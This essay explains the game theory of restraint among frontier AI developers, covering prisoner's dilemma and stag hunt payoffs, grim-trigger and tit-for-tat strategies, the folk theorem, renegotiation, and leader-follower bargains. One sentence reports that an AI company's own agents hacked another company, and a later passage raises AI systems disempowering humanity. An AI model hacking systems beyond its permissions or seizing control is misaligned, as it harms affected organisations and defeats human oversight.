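# Restraint and signalling in repeated competition between AI developers

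## The game: developers who choose each period whether to hold back

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete with the same few rivals each time they develop a new model. Each time, a company can race, which means developing as fast as it can, or show restraint, which means giving up some competitive advantage to develop or release the model more slowly or more safely. The better choice depends on what its rivals do now and how they will respond next time. Economists and philosophers have used game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, to ask when restraint among AI developers can last.

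At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he answered, as Robert Wright reported in NonZero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him adding that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". On a separate Davos panel, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who expects human-level AI sooner than Hassabis does, said that he preferred Hassabis's slower timeline. The moderator pointed out that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we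 slow down".

The World Economic Forum's transcript shows that Amodei was talking about China in that last remark. He goes on to say that he is "very confident" he and Hassabis could work out the competition between their own companies. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* and *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), both quote the remark as a comment on slowing down in general. Both also credit Amodei with saying that a slower pace "would be better for the world", but the Forum's transcript and the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute those words to Hassabis. Amodei therefore saw enforcement as a problem between states much more than between companies. Much of what follows is about whether he is right about the companies.

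### What holding back looks like

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a responsible developer must be willing, among other things, to test during development, delay a release and abandon an unsafe project. Such a developer spends money and time, and may also end up with a weaker product, forgo revenue from systems it never builds, or lose the advantage of being first. Restraint comes in four main forms, and rivals can see some of them much better than others.

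- Slower training: the developer trains its next model later, or with less computing power, than it could. Rivals can hardly see this. From outside it looks like a shortage of chips or a training run that failed.
- A pause: the developer stops some or all training for a time. Rivals mostly depend on an announcement. In the summer of 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had paused its model training after its own agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.
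- Delayed release: rivals see when a model comes out but not when it was ready, unless the developer says so. Anthropic told the world in April 2026 what its Claude Mythos model could do while the model was still unreleased, and from then on anyone could see that it was holding something back.
- More safety spending: rivals can read published research and test reports. They cannot easily check how much staff time or computing power went into safety, or whether it changed anything. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about customers, who have no direct way to assess how safe a complex model is.

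Restraint is hard to observe because it is the gap between what a developer did and what it could have done, and outsiders rarely know what it could have done. Even when they do find out that a rival has changed its behaviour, they find out after a delay, called the detection lag.

A related term, pacing, means letting capability grow no faster than safety work advances. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" by the time of the Axios report. The frontier is the capability level of the most advanced developer, called the leader. Any developer behind the leader is a follower.

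### One period, four payoffs

Take two developers, A and B, who are equally advanced. In each period (a year, say, or one generation of models) each decides whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other is deciding. This single-period choice, together with its payoffs, is the stage game. In a repeated game the players face it over and over. Four payoffs describe it:

- T, the temptation: what a developer gets by racing while its rival holds back.
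- R, the reward: what each gets if both hold back.
- P, the punishment: what each gets if both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff: what a developer gets by holding back while its rival races.

The payoffs cover everything the developer cares about, including profit, market share and its stake in avoiding a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate, and four of them correspond directly to these payoffs. Large shared gains from cooperation raise R, and large shared losses from mutual defection lower P. Limited exposure to a rival that does not reciprocate keeps S from falling too far, and limited gains from exploiting a rival keep T down. The remaining factor is trust, which concerns what each side expects the other to do.

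The order of the four numbers determines what kind of game it is. The tables below use the same numbers, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in three different orders. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. If the developers play only once, a promise to hold back is not credible, because each would break it even if certain that the other would keep it.

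In a stag hunt, R > T > P > S:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best reply is to do whatever B does, and there are two equilibria: both hold back, or both race. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back gives A an average of 5q and racing gives 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one third. Both can keep holding back without punishments or bribes, but a developer that doubts its rival enough will race, even though it would much prefer that both held back.

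In deadlock, T > P > R > S:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both developers race, and both prefer the race to mutual restraint, so they have no reason to agree to hold back. Either would hold back only if the payoffs changed, through outside intervention or new beliefs about the danger.

### Which game is it?

Transformer and Axios both call the developers' position a prisoner's dilemma, but the Davos remarks are not enough to establish that. Someone who sincerely says he would welcome a pause by everybody prefers R to P, which rules out deadlock but not the other two games. Distinguishing between those two would require knowing what Hassabis or Amodei would do if he were certain that every rival had already stopped.

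A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds. The essay treats restraint as not building superintelligence at all, and it assumes that one side wins outright. For example, suppose winning is worth 10, losing to a rival is worth −10, and a loss of control is worth −90 to everybody. If nobody builds, nothing happens, so R = 0. If the winner has a 5% chance of losing control, a developer racing alone gets 10 with probability 0.95 and −90 with probability 0.05, which averages 5. If both race with equal chances, the wins and losses cancel, leaving a 5% chance of −90, which averages −4.5. A developer that holds back while its rival builds averages −14.

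| Assumptions | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, losing costs 10 | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% risk, losing costs 10 | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | stag hunt |
| 2% risk, losing costs only 2 | 8 | 0 | 2.1 | −3.8 | deadlock |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when racing alone stops being better than mutual restraint. If W is the value of winning and D the size of the disaster, that happens when the risk reaches W / (W + D), which is 10% here. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had claimed that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". On this formula, the threshold is 50% when disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good, so the disagreement is about stakes at least as much as probabilities. One reader of the essay objected that victory might look enormously valuable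 to a decision-maker who expects AI to save him from ageing and death.

The penalty for losing does not appear in the threshold, as the essay's author points out, but it changes how much trust a stag hunt requires. In the 20% row, A should hold back only if it thinks the probability that B will do so is at least 44%. Raising the penalty from 10 to 50 raises that figure to 71%. Two developers can also be in different games at once if they estimate the risk differently. One that puts the risk at 5% is tempted to press ahead even if its rival holds back, while the rival, which puts it at 20%, needs only assurance that the other will hold back.

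This analysis applies to a choice between building and not building. A developer that only slows down still carries some risk and earns some profit, so its R is not zero and its threshold is harder to work out.

### What changes when the developers meet again

Early formal work on AI races did not include repeated choices. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh note that questions about what rivals observe or how they coordinate over time do not arise in a static race like this.

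Game theorists compare payoffs from different periods of a repeated game using a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. If each period is a year and δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today, and a payoff of 3 every year forever, starting today, is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. A developer that is impatient or doubts there will be a next period has a low δ.

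Players who meet again can also make their choices depend on history. A strategy is then a plan that specifies a choice after every possible history, including histories nobody expects. A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until a rival defects and then punishes the rival. A grim trigger is a trigger strategy in which the punishment never ends.

A developer might threaten to publish its best model for anyone to copy if a rival speeds up, but the rival can ignore the threat if carrying it out would ruin the developer. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs. It is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy, after any history of play, so each player must want to carry out its threats if they are triggered.

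This makes retaliation possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that races against a restrained rival gains 2 today (5 instead of 3). If the rival responds by racing from then on, the first developer loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). Whether that loss deters racing depends on δ. The folk theorem, a family of results about patient players, gives the general conditions.

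Repetition also lets developers learn about each other. Each has a type, meaning hidden preferences, such as whether it would return restraint or exploit it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which borrows from earlier work by Kreps and Wilson, firms may suspect that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. Suppose developer A thinks there is a 50% chance that developer B is a reciprocator and a 50% chance that it is an exploiter. Reciprocators answer restraint with restraint 90% of the time, and exploiters do so 30% of the time. If B answers A's restraint with restraint in one period, A's estimate that B is a reciprocator rises to 75%. If B does so again, the estimate rises to 90%.

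That calculation assumes that the types behave differently. Game theorists call this separating behaviour, and it lets an observer tell the types apart. In pooling behaviour, both types act alike, so the observer learns nothing. Wright remarked that Hassabis's answer at Davos was easy to give, since nobody expects all the rivals to agree soon. The answer is an example of pooling because a chief executive could give it without losing anything, whether or not they meant it. A costly signal is an act that reveals a type because the other type would lose too much by copying it.

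Because developers care about their reputations, early restraint is weaker evidence of character than it appears. An exploiter who expects many more rounds may hold back for a while so that others take it for a reciprocator, and then exploit them later, when more is at stake. It does still hold back in the meantime. Customers and regulators also form opinions of developers, and Askell and colleagues expect a company that looks far enough ahead in its dealings with both groups to give more weight to the value of responsible development.

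### Why an AI race is not a pure repeated game

In a pure repeated game, every period starts from the same place, and a bad round affects later ones only through what the players remember. AI developers, however, carry their capability forward. Suppose A and B both start at a capability of 10, and that a year of racing adds 2 while a year of holding back adds 1. If A holds back for a year while B races, they end at 11 and 12, and if both hold back from then on, the gap stays at 1. In the prisoner's dilemma table, A loses 3 once by wrongly trusting B. If a one-point gap also lowers A's payoff by 0.5 in every later year, then with δ = 0.9 the later losses add 4.5, for a total of 7.5. A can close the gap by racing for a year while B holds back, so retaliation here is also a way of catching up.

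Economists often study such games using Markov perfect equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state, such as who leads and by how much. Two developers who are tied therefore act the same way whether they reached the tie by cooperating or by cheating. Past cheating affects later choices only if it has changed the state.

The payoffs also depend on the state. A follower who is far behind can do little to punish the leader, which weakens any trigger strategy. But Askell and colleagues, drawing on studies of research races that never end, observe that a leader with a long lead also has less reason to cut corners. In 2019 they considered it speculative that AI development had a definite endpoint, and they allowed that it might be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also warned that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can free-ride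 on the leader's research. Where that is true, T falls, and a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt even if the model includes no catastrophe.

A disaster could also end the game. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. In an AI race, this rate may depend on how far the developers have already advanced the frontier, in which case their own moves affect how many more periods there will be.

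Writers who weigh these features differently have arrived at five views of restraint.

1. Restraint can last because rivals meet again, and a developer that races today stands to lose more from their retaliation than it gains.
2. A race with a finish line defeats restraint, because nobody can punish the winner afterwards and the developers know this beforehand.
3. Shared danger makes restraint pay for itself, since beyond some level of risk each developer would rather stop, provided that the others stop too.
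4. Restraint shows good intentions when it costs enough, and rivals who learn that a developer will reciprocate become readier to hold back themselves.
5. One developer's restraint only changes who leads, because the others carry on as before and the frontier advances without it.

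## The view that restraint lasts because rivals can retaliate later

If retaliation would be harmful enough to them, even entirely selfish companies will keep a truce. They don't need a government to enforce it, goodwill towards each other, or agreement about how dangerous AI is. Each only has to expect to compete with the others again and care about what happens then. Frontier developers look like good candidates for such a truce because there are few of them, they know who their rivals are, and none of them could cheat and then disappear.

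### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose both developers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) use a grim trigger, so a single year of racing ends the truce permanently. Developer A is deciding whether to race this year.

If A holds back now and in every later year, it gets R each time, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If A races, it gets T this year. B races from next year on, and A can do no better against a racing rival than to race too, so A gets P in every later year:

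T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good as racing when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Moving the terms with δ to one side gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what A gains by cheating for one year.

| δ | A keeps holding back | A races now |
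|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

A faces the same choice every year, so if racing this year would leave A no better off, racing in a later year would not either. The threat is also credible, because once both developers are racing, either one would get 0 instead of 1 by holding back alone. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that under this strategy even the player that broke the truce keeps defecting. The two grim-trigger strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

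Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. When the discount factor is below 0.5, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period. At 0.5, many more equilibria appear, including cooperation backed by a grim trigger. A small drop in patience can therefore end cooperation that looked secure.

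δ also reflects the chance of a next period, so doubt that the competition will continue can end a truce too. A company that values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's and sees a 60% chance of a next period has a δ of 0.57 and should keep the truce. If its estimate of that chance falls to 50%, its δ falls to 0.475 and it should race. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress could make development more like a game played once, which would lower δ. Slow detection has a similar effect, because a cheater collects T for longer before anyone responds.

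### What moves the threshold

Askell and colleagues list five factors for a game played once, but these factors also apply to the repeated game. Three of them change the threshold directly. The table shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time.

| Factor | Change | Threshold for δ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 0.50 |
| Shared upside | R rises from 3 to 4 | 0.25 |
| Low advantage | T falls from 5 to 4 | 0.33 |
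| Shared downside | P falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Low exposure | S rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 |

A truce is easier to keep when an all-out race would be worse for everybody (a lower P), because the race is the punishment for cheating and a harsher punishment is a stronger deterrent. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can reduce both T and P by paying less for unsafe products, and regulators can do so by fining companies that neglect safety. They also expect a close contest between the front-runners to raise T by making cheating more valuable.

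Exposure and trust do not appear in the inequality because the derivation assumed that A knew B's strategy. A real developer does not know it. Suppose δ = 0.9 and A thinks that B either uses a grim trigger or races whatever happens. Adding up the payoffs over all years gives a new table, with A's total first:

| | B uses a grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| A uses a grim trigger | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
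| A always races | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues also point out. If p is the probability that B uses a grim trigger, A should try restraint when 16p is at least 1 − p, or when p is at least about 6%. The threshold is this low because A has only one bad year if the attempt fails but benefits indefinitely if it succeeds.

A needs a higher p when S is lower or when it is less patient. If S were −5 instead of 0, A would need p to be at least 27%. With S back at 0 and δ at 0.6, it would need at least 50%. So a developer may be patient enough for mutual restraint to work and still race, because it doubts its rival or because being wrong about it even once would do too much harm.

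Askell and colleagues say that trust between players who meet repeatedly consists of believing both that a rival will cooperate if you do and that it will not cooperate if you do not. A developer that everyone expects to hold back regardless meets only the first condition. Its rivals could race without losing anything later, so a company that wants rivals to return its restraint must convince them that the restraint is conditional.

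### What the folk theorem allows

The totals above compare only two strategies. The repeated game has many more, and the folk theorem describes what patient players can achieve with them. Friedman (1971), whose result Fudenberg and Maskin restate, proved an early version. If an outcome gives every player more than they would get in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, sufficiently patient players can sustain it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof uses the grim trigger again. Everyone plays their part until somebody deviates, and then everyone plays that Nash equilibrium for good. This works for any number of players, so the result covers five developers as well as two.

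Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to outcomes that give each player more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this payoff is P, so the two results cover the same outcomes. In other games the players may have punishments harsher than a return to ordinary competition, but it is difficult to make players willing to inflict them. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having the players punish for a limited number of periods, and then punish anyone who failed to take part.

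With three or more players, their proof also requires a way to reward those who carried out the punishment. They call this condition "full dimensionality". Roughly, it must be possible to make one player better off without also making all the others better off. Three developers whose payoffs always rose and fell together would not meet this condition, because two of them could not hurt the third without hurting themselves equally.

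All these results require that the players be patient, see what the others did in the past, and know of no final period. Another serious weakness of the results as a guide to what AI companies will do is that permanent racing is also an equilibrium of the same game, at every value of δ. If B will race whatever A does, A should race too, and B can reason the same way about A.

The developers could also take turns, with one racing in odd years and the other in even years, and go back to constant racing if either breaks the pattern. At δ = 0.9, this is worth 26.3 to the one that races first and 23.7 to the other, compared with 30 each from mutual restraint and 10 each from constant racing. Taking turns also works at δ = 0.4, when the developers are too impatient to keep up mutual restraint.

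Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the theorem as the result that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The theorem shows that selfish companies could restrain themselves without an enforcer, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Ten years of uninterrupted racing would be as consistent with it as ten years of restraint. A forecast would also require an account of how the players settle on a particular equilibrium.

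### Tit for tat

In 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, asked people to submit strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and had a computer play them against each other. According to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), he received 14 entries and ran games of 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, which the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

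Axelrod then held a larger tournament. According to his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, it attracted 62 entries from experts and computer hobbyists, and tit for tat won again. He writes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that all the entrants knew the results of the earlier tournament, so they could try to design a strategy to beat tit for tat.

A tit-for-tat player can never finish a match ahead of its opponent, since it defects only after the opponent has. It wins tournaments because it does well with partners who are willing to cooperate and loses very little to the rest. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two tit-for-tat players score 600 each over 200 rounds, while two players who always defect score 200 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets one who always defects, the defector wins by 204 to 199.

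If 2 tit-for-tat players compete in a field with 98 constant racers and everyone plays everyone else, each tit-for-tat player ends with 20,102 points and each racer with 19,808. The tit-for-tat players finish ahead because of the one match they play against each other. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), which Axelrod wrote with the biologist William Hamilton, argues more generally that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started in an asocial world and resist invasion once established.

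People drew four lessons from the tournaments: never defect first, retaliate when the other player defects, be ready to cooperate again, and be easy to read. A developer following them would not be the first to break a truce. It would respond quickly if a rival broke it, slow down again when the rival did, and announce this rule in advance. Askell and colleagues also value forgiveness because it can stop a mistake or misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust.

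Tit for tat's success depends on which strategies it plays against. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) got the original Fortran programs running on modern computers, and tit for tat won again. But the original tournament turned out to be especially favourable to it, and newer strategies had difficulty displacing it as long as the original entries made up most of the field. A group of four or five AI companies is much smaller than Axelrod's field, and a company playing tit for tat could easily be the only one in the group that reciprocates.

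Tit for tat also punishes more lightly than a grim trigger, so it needs more patient players to work. A developer that races for one year and then holds back while its rival retaliates gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. This leaves it no better off only if δ is at least two thirds. The rival also has a reason not to retaliate. If both use tit for tat, one act of retaliation leads to another, and they take turns exploiting each other indefinitely. At δ = 0.9, that is worth 26.3 to the developer that was cheated, while ignoring the offence would be worth 30.

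### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

The grim trigger does not have this defect, since no developer gains by ending the punishment alone. However, both would gain by ending it together, and Farrell and Maskin (1989) based an objection on this in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Suppose B has cheated and the two developers are about to race for ever, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 10 to each. If B suggests that they forget the cheating and go back to holding back, which would be worth 30 to each, A would gain by accepting.

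If B can foresee that call, the threat no longer deters it. It can take 5 this year and 3 in every later year, for a total of 32. Farrell and Maskin thought it inconsistent to base cooperation on the prospect of endless mutual defection, because players who believe they can sustain cooperation are unlikely to give it up for ever after one of them cheats once.

Their answer is to choose a punishment that the victim enjoys. After B cheats, B must hold back for a year while A races, and then both hold back again. At δ = 0.9 the sums come out as follows:

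- A gets 5 in the year of punishment and 3 a year afterwards, for a total of 32. It would get only 30 by forgiving B at once, so it has no interest in B's telephone call.
- B gets 0 in that year and 3 a year afterwards, which is worth 27. If it refuses and races, it gets 1 and faces the same punishment a year later, which is worth 25.3. So it accepts.
- Before any of this, B can see that cheating is worth 5 now plus 27 starting next year, or 29.3 in all. Keeping the truce is worth 30.

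A one-year punishment of this kind deters cheating when δ is at least two thirds. More carefully designed punishments deter it at lower values of δ. In a follow-up, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin report that Eric van Damme had corrected a claim in early versions of their notes. He showed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma survives renegotiation at the same discount factors as without it, so the threshold remains 0.5. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019), Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found a mistaken step in one of Farrell and Maskin's more general proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

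For AI developers, the equivalent would be for the company that jumped ahead to skip a generation of models while the others caught up. This is more plausible than a promise to race forever, and also repairs the damage when capability carries over from year to year. But it would be hard for the offender, which would have to stop advancing in full view of its investors and customers to make up for a decision it may not admit it made.

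Whether cooperation survives renegotiation also depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the victim can always profit while the offender is punished. Farrell and Maskin found that two firms competing on price alone could sustain the highest joint profit despite being able to renegotiate, but only if each received at least almost a third of it. In a modified game of stone, scissors and paper, no cooperation survived. A truce among AI companies that left one of them with very little might fail for the same reason as a lopsided price agreement.

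The freedom to talk weakens threats, but it also makes permanent racing harder to explain. Farrell and Maskin define a stronger test, under which an equilibrium fails if the players could move to another renegotiation-proof equilibrium that both prefer. Permanent racing between patient players in a prisoner's dilemma fails this test, because mutual restraint is available and better for both. This is the closest the theory comes to selecting among the outcomes that the folk theorem allows. The test applies only to rivals who can discuss their plans freely and are good at reaching agreement.

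### A leader, a follower and the gap between them

Everything so far has assumed that the developers are equals and that each year starts afresh. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, put retaliation into a race in which knowledge accumulates. Their players are two states, one ahead of the other, and each state's research can include the work of companies under its influence. In every period:

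- Each side decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν, and with probability φ it causes a failure, such as an accident, that costs both sides λ.
- Each discovery that advances the frontier has a probability θ of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on the winner gains τ in every period and the loser pays κ.
- The side with more knowledge decides how much of it to give to the other.

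A piece of knowledge is worth α per period to the leader while only the leader has it. Once the follower has it too, each gets α/2.

If the two sides ignore what happened in earlier periods, they usually race until one wins or falls so far behind that it gives up. When Stafford and Trager let each side respond to the other's past behaviour, a bargain becomes possible. The follower does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the follower starts researching, both return to racing permanently. The bargain guarantees the leader's victory and gives the follower a growing stock of knowledge without research. Both also suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is trying out new technology.

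Whether the bargain holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. A follower that is close behind has a good chance of overtaking the leader, so it prefers to race. A leader that is far ahead expects to win anyway, so it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The follower breaks it when the lead is one, and the leader breaks it when the lead is three or more. In this example, δ is 0.95, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4, and each side's research causes an expected 0.25 of damage per period to both.

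The sizes of the payoffs help to explain why. Each piece of knowledge that the leader gives away lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, or 8.55 in present value. Losing the race instead of winning it would lower its payoff by 5 per period, or 95 in present value when the race ends. The leader repeatedly accepts the smaller loss only if doing so removes a real risk of the larger one. When Stafford and Trager reduce κ from 4 to 1, the larger loss shrinks to 38 and the leader refuses to share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of bargain easier.

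A middling gap is needed only when the stakes of transformative AI are high, discoveries are frequent but rarely transformative, and ordinary advances are moderately valuable. If ordinary advances are worth little, a follower far enough behind will stay out of the race with or without a bargain, and if they are worth too much, no gap will work.

Stafford and Trager also ask why the leader does not simply pay the follower to stay out. Payment sometimes works, including in some cases where sharing does not. But it does not stop the gap from growing, and the follower may eventually fall too far behind to threaten anyone, at which point the leader stops paying. A follower that expects this will start racing earlier, and a leader that expects the follower to race will stop paying earlier still. In such cases, the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the arrangement never starts. Shared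 knowledge keeps the follower close enough to retaliate, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. For some values, the bargain survives even if one side cannot see whether the other is complying.

The model is hard to apply to restraint among companies for two reasons. Only the follower holds back while the leader keeps researching, so the bargain reduces accidents without requiring any slowdown at the frontier. The bargain also depends on the leader having knowledge to trade. If followers can learn most of what they want from its published research and products, they have little reason to stop racing in exchange for the rest.

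Stafford and Trager offer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example. Under it, most states gave up the pursuit of nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a simple ban on spreading the weapons. They added the promise of civilian help after states without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within ten years. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was meant as a bargain of this kind, and some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also had International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that the non-nuclear states kept their side, so its record doesn't show how well such a bargain would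 hold if only the threat of retaliation enforced it.

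## The view that a race with a finish line defeats restraint

The threat of retaliation deters a developer from cheating only if its rivals will still be able to retaliate. Some people think they will not, because one developer will eventually win the race by being first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. The winner would have nothing to fear from the rivals it had cheated. If all the developers foresee this, the threat may stop deterring them long before anyone wins.

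### A state that nobody can leave

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that superintelligence would be an "absorbing" state, one that is permanent once entered. The winner would not need total control of the world, only enough capability to improve faster than anyone could follow, so that the others stopped competing and gave in. The post contrasts this with nuclear weapons, since a state does not win by having a bomb, and if it used one, its enemies would know within minutes and could strike back. A developer might pass the decisive level of AI capability before anyone else knew.

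The post adds an argument from minimax regret, a rule for choosing without knowing the probabilities. The chooser works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, then picks the option for which this worst-case gap is smallest. A developer that pauses while a rival secretly wins loses an enormous prize, while one that cheats and gets caught suffers a limited penalty, such as sanctions. The post concludes that a rational actor will cheat, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

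The best reply in the comments is that the AI systems themselves might win, leaving humanity extinct or permanently powerless. A developer that cheated would then lose too, and might do better by waiting while people learned how to build such systems safely. The commenter also thought that a pause would be painful but easy to verify, as long as nobody built very advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The post's author answered that limiting hardware does not limit capability, because a better method might reach the decisive level with permitted hardware. The author also worried that a pause would favour the most reckless developers, because they would be the most likely to cheat.

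The commenter's first point defeats the argument from regret. Suppose winning is worth 100, getting caught is worth −20 and a loss of control is worth −500. The worst regret from pausing is about 100. The worst regret from cheating is 20 if getting caught is the worst that can happen, but 500 if cheating could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so even a remote chance of such a disaster changes the preferred choice from cheating to pausing. The argument about the absorbing state still stands because it does not depend on this rule.

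*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the race has a finish line. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most kinds of work. People who favour racing expect it to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the power to take control over everyone else. The paper argues that the first developer's chance of gaining such an advantage may be lower than it seems. If rivals could still resist or catch up, they could also retaliate.

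### Counting back from a known last period

In the simplest race with a finish line, everybody knows which period is the last. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) sets out the standard reasoning. Suppose that A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma for ten generations of models. Neither can be punished after the tenth, so both race in it. Both know they will race in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first. Each developer ends up with a total of 10, although mutual restraint would have given each 30.

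This method, called backward induction, gives the same answer for a thousand generations as for ten, but it needs two strong assumptions. First, the stage game must have only one equilibrium. A stag hunt has more than one, and both developers could hold back even in the last generation, so the unravelling need not begin. Second, the number of generations must be common knowledge, meaning that each developer knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this second assumption makes cooperation possible. AI developers are far from meeting it, since none of them can say which generation of models will be the last.

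### When nobody knows which period is the last

Suppose instead that the race ends after each year with probability q, for reasons the developers do not control, and that nobody wins a prize. The chance that there will be no next year lowers the discount factor from δ to δ(1 − q). If δ = 0.95, the lowered factor stays above the grim trigger's threshold of 0.5 until q reaches about 47%, at which point the race would last only about two years on average.

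The LessWrong post is therefore wrong to claim that the folk theorem requires some chance of the game continuing for ever. If q is 10%, the race has about a 0.5% chance of lasting more than 50 years and no chance of lasting for ever, yet δ′ is 0.855, well above the 0.5 required for restraint. The same footnote in the post makes the better point that superintelligence would end the race because a developer chose to win it, not at random, and that developer would collect the reward.

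The calculation can include this reward. Let W be the value of winning, and suppose that racing for a year while the rival holds back raises a developer's chance of winning by x. The developer gains T − R this year, as before, plus xW. It loses R − P in every later year in which the race continues. Restraint survives if

(T − R) + xW ≤ δ′(R − P) / (1 − δ′).

With δ = 0.95 and q = 0.2, δ′ is 0.76 and the right-hand side is 6.33. If x is 0.1, the condition is 2 + 0.1W ≤ 6.33, so restraint fails once W exceeds about 43. For comparison, the whole future of mutual restraint is worth 12.5. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for real developers. The table gives the largest prize W at which restraint holds for other values of q and x.

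| Chance that the race ends each year | x = 0.01 | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,651 | 165 | 33 |
| 10% | 979 | 98 | 20 |
| 20% | 433 | 43 | 8.7 |
| 40% | 65 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

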